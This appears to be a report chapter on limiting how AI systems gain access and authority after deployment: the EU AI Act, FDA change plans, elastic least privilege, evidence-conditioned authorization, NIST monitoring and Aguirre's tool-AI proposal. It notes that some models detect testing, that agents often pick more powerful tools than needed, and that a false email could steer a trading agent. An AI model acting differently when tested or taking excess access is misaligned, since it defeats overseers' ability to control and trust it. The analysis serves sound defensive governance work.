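California gives permission for particular roads and conditions, whereas the EU AI Act sets duties according to a system's intended purpose. The Act classes some purposes as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, judging creditworthiness and helping to run a power network safely. Developers of these systems must manage their risks, document how they work, design them so that people can oversee them, and assess them before sale.

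Article 25 covers what happens when somebody else changes the system. A deployer takes on the developer's duties if it

- changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk;
- substantially modifies a system that is already high-risk and remains so;
- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market.

A modification is substantial if the developer didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the Act or changes the system's intended purpose. A developer can therefore describe some future changes in the original assessment and make them later without repeating the assessment.

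Suppose the grain firm from the earlier examples has bought a general office assistant, and a manager starts using it to rank job applicants. The Act lists this use as high-risk, so the firm legally becomes the provider and takes on duties that its supplier would otherwise have had. The supplier must give the firm the necessary information and help, unless the supplier had clearly ruled out turning the assistant into a high-risk system.

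Connecting the firm's wheat forecaster to a brokerage account would increase its reach far more, but trading wheat isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk purposes, so Article 25 wouldn't make the firm a provider. Financial rules may still limit the trades. The AI Act mainly addresses how a system may affect people's safety and rights, and it doesn't require companies to justify every new connection.

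An amendment that came into force in July also postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the National Law Review reported. Until the duties apply, the manager who ranks applicants has to follow laws on data protection and discrimination but not these parts of the AI Act. The Act also largely exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless someone significantly changes their design, which gives their owners a reason not to change them.

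### Planned changes to medical devices

Since December 2022, American law has let the maker of a medical device seek approval for changes before making them. The maker submits a "predetermined change control plan" with its application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The plan describes the changes the maker expects, how it will develop and test each one, and what benefits and risks they could bring. If the FDA approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application.

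For example, a company might sell software that looks for bleeding in brain scans and alerts a radiologist. Its plan could allow it to retrain the software for a new kind of scanner. The new version could go to hospitals straight away only if it found at least 95% of the bleeds in a fixed set of test scans, didn't raise too many false alarms, and passed the plan's other tests.

The plan lets the company improve the software, but only within the device's intended use. If the company wanted the software to find tumours as well, it would need to go back to the FDA with new evidence.

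The limits are much weaker when a doctor makes the change. The FDA generally doesn't regulate how doctors practise medicine, and American law lets them use an approved device for conditions it wasn't approved for. A radiologist could therefore use the software's alerts for patients it was never tested on. The maker couldn't advertise that use, but wouldn't need to if doctors discovered it themselves. A hospital that altered the software and supplied it to others might count as a manufacturer.

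### Least privilege and expiring access

Unlike most laws on AI, the rule of least privilege can apply to every file and account, but few organisations follow it closely. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, cite one company's analysis, which found that cloud accounts used only 1% of their permissions. They also cite a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed.

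Agents make the rule harder to follow because their tasks keep changing. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to summarise the open problems in one GitHub project, which takes two read-only tools. If the programmer logs the agent in with a common type of access token, it gets about 40 tools, including 16 that can make changes, and can use them in every project the programmer can open. A narrower token would be safer, but it might not be enough if the next task is to fix the code.

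Asking the user for approval each time may not keep a system narrow, because people may stop reading the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a developer's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of requests. That figure doesn't prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been reasonable. Agents don't reliably choose the narrower option either. In another study the paper cites, six of 11 models chose a more powerful tool than they needed in over 30% of cases.

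Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic" least privilege. The agent starts with a small baseline of access and can temporarily gain more, up to a limit its owner has set. Each extension expires after a fixed time and uses up part of a budget that slowly refills. More powerful access uses more of the budget. For example, reading might have a weight of 1, writing 3, and changing settings or other people's permissions 9. The agent can see these weights when it plans its work, and can save budget by giving up access early.

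Some combinations are forbidden at any price. One rule stops an agent from having untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to act on the outside world in the same session. The price rises as the agent approaches that combination, through the multiplier

s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent already has. With one of the three parts, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two it is 3, and the system refuses any request for the remaining part. The parts also stay on the agent's record for the rest of the session, because it may remember a confidential document after losing permission to open it.

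This could catch some dangerous pairs of connections that a manager misses when approving them months apart, but only if somebody labels the connections well. If the grain firm labeled its growers' mailbox as untrusted input and the brokerage account as a way to act, the forecaster would have only two of the three parts. It could therefore borrow both, and a grower could still move the firm's trades with a false email. To prevent that, the firm would have to label the mailbox as sensitive too, or add its own rule against that pair.

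Companies already sell systems that lend staff extra permissions for a limited time. The elastic version for agents is still a proposal, and Parkinson and colleagues leave open how well it would work. An agent may ignore the prices, since it has no natural reason to save its budget. The design also lets the owner raise the baseline if the agent keeps asking for the same access, so a firm could still widen its agent's access in small steps, though it would have a record of who approved them.

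### Authority that depends on evidence

A time limit removes access whether or not anything has gone wrong. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) instead proposes removing access when the reasons for granting it no longer hold. The owner sets a maximum level of authority, and the software records the evidence that supports each level and the conditions in which that evidence applies.

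Suppose the grain firm tests its forecaster's trading only in years with ordinary rainfall, and then a severe drought begins. The model, its login and the firm's policy haven't changed, but the tests no longer apply. The system could reduce the size of the forecaster's trades, require a trader to approve them, or limit it to giving advice again. If the forecaster later passed tests on drought years, it could regain its earlier authority.

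An agent may get approval for an order before its authority shrinks and send the order afterwards. To catch this, Shajari numbers each state of the agent's authority. An order approved under number 41 might still be waiting when new evidence reduces the trading limit and the number becomes 42. The last checkpoint before the broker then rejects the order, and the agent has to request approval again.

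Shajari tested this in controlled scenarios with a trading agent and a simulated broker. The software reduced and restored authority as designed, and it rejected outdated orders. The tests covered one version of the program in one field, and they don't show that its rules would prevent losses in a real market. Somebody still has to notice that the drought makes the old evidence irrelevant.

The evidence for simpler limits is stronger. Google's cooling AI and the Würzburg satellite both ran real equipment with separate limits and a way to return to ordinary control. Those systems had a few measurable conditions, such as temperature or rotation speed. An office agent can do harm by sending an accurate document to the wrong person, and a numerical limit for that is much harder to write.

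### Monitoring after deployment

Any control that responds to changing conditions depends on monitoring. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reviews current practice. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies.

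The report explains why tests before release aren't enough. A model may give different answers to the same question, users do things the testers didn't think of, and some models can detect that somebody is testing them. It divides monitoring into six kinds:

- functionality, or whether the system still works as intended;
- operations, or whether the service runs consistently;
- human factors, such as whether people can understand the system;
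- security against attacks and misuse;
- compliance with laws and other rules;
- large-scale effects on people.

None of these directly shows whether a system has gained connections since its owner installed it. Security or compliance staff might notice, but a system could work perfectly and break no rule while its access grew every month. A company would need to keep its own record of the system's permissions to find out.

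Rao and colleagues found wide agreement that organisations should monitor AI after deployment, but much less agreement on how. They describe the methods and even the vocabulary as "nascent". Workshop participants repeatedly asked for guidance. Open questions include how often to check a system and how much of the checking to automate. Companies also share little information about incidents and have trouble finding staff who can do the work.

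The report lists problems and opinions but doesn't test whether monitoring prevents harm. OpenAI's experience suggests that monitoring's value depends on how quickly it finds a problem and what happens next. OpenAI's staff found the Medicare breach in old records about two months late, when they could no longer stop it. Monitoring would be more useful if it found unneeded permissions before anyone misused them, and if somebody then had the authority and a reason to remove them.

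### Aguirre's proposal to stop short of general agents

The limits described so far each apply to one system or use, but Aguirre proposes a limit on what developers may build at all. He thinks the danger comes from combining high levels of autonomy, generality (the range of things a system can do) and intelligence (how well it does them). Under his proposal, developers would build powerful tools that don't combine all three, at least until people understood how to control systems that do.

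A chess program is highly intelligent but narrow, and a chat assistant may be general but need a person to direct each step. Aguirre would allow both. He believes such tools could bring most of the benefits people want from AI, including advances in medicine and science. His use of "tool AI" covers more than systems that only give information, because a narrow system may act on its own.

To enforce the limit, he wants governments to track the computation used to train and run large models and set hard caps on it. He considers this practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be strictly liable for any harm, so a victim wouldn't have to prove carelessness. Developers of more limited systems would get some protection from that liability. The most capable systems would also have to meet safety requirements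 before anyone could build or release them.

The main objection is that competition would undo the agreement, since a company or country that broke it could gain a large advantage. Aguirre himself writes that companies hope to automate a significant share of a world economy worth about $100 trillion a year, and that governments fear a rival will get a decisive military lead. Political support also looks weak. In September 2026 President Trump said the United States was not going to be "putting on brakes", as the Los Angeles Times reported, although he had just agreed with China's president to share information about AI dangers.

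Aguirre replies that governments have limited nuclear weapons and human genetic engineering despite similar pressures. A legal cap would also protect a cautious company from domestic rivals, which a voluntary promise can't do. OpenAI's pause supports this argument a little, because it shows that a leading developer will accept some delay while competing. But OpenAI resumed training within a week of announcing the pause, and Aguirre is asking for years of restraint.

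The proposal would also allow many smaller cases of widening. A wheat-only forecaster that trades without approval has a lot of autonomy but very little generality, so the grain firm could still build it, even though it could lose other people's money. Caps on computation don't limit access either, since a modest model could stay far below the cap while connected to every file and bank account in a company.

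Autonomy is also the easiest of the three properties to change after release. If a general and intelligent assistant asks before each step, a deployer can turn the questions off or write a short program that answers "yes" to all of them. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can try to prevent this, but if it lets people download the model, it can limit only the model's generality and intelligence, and only before release.
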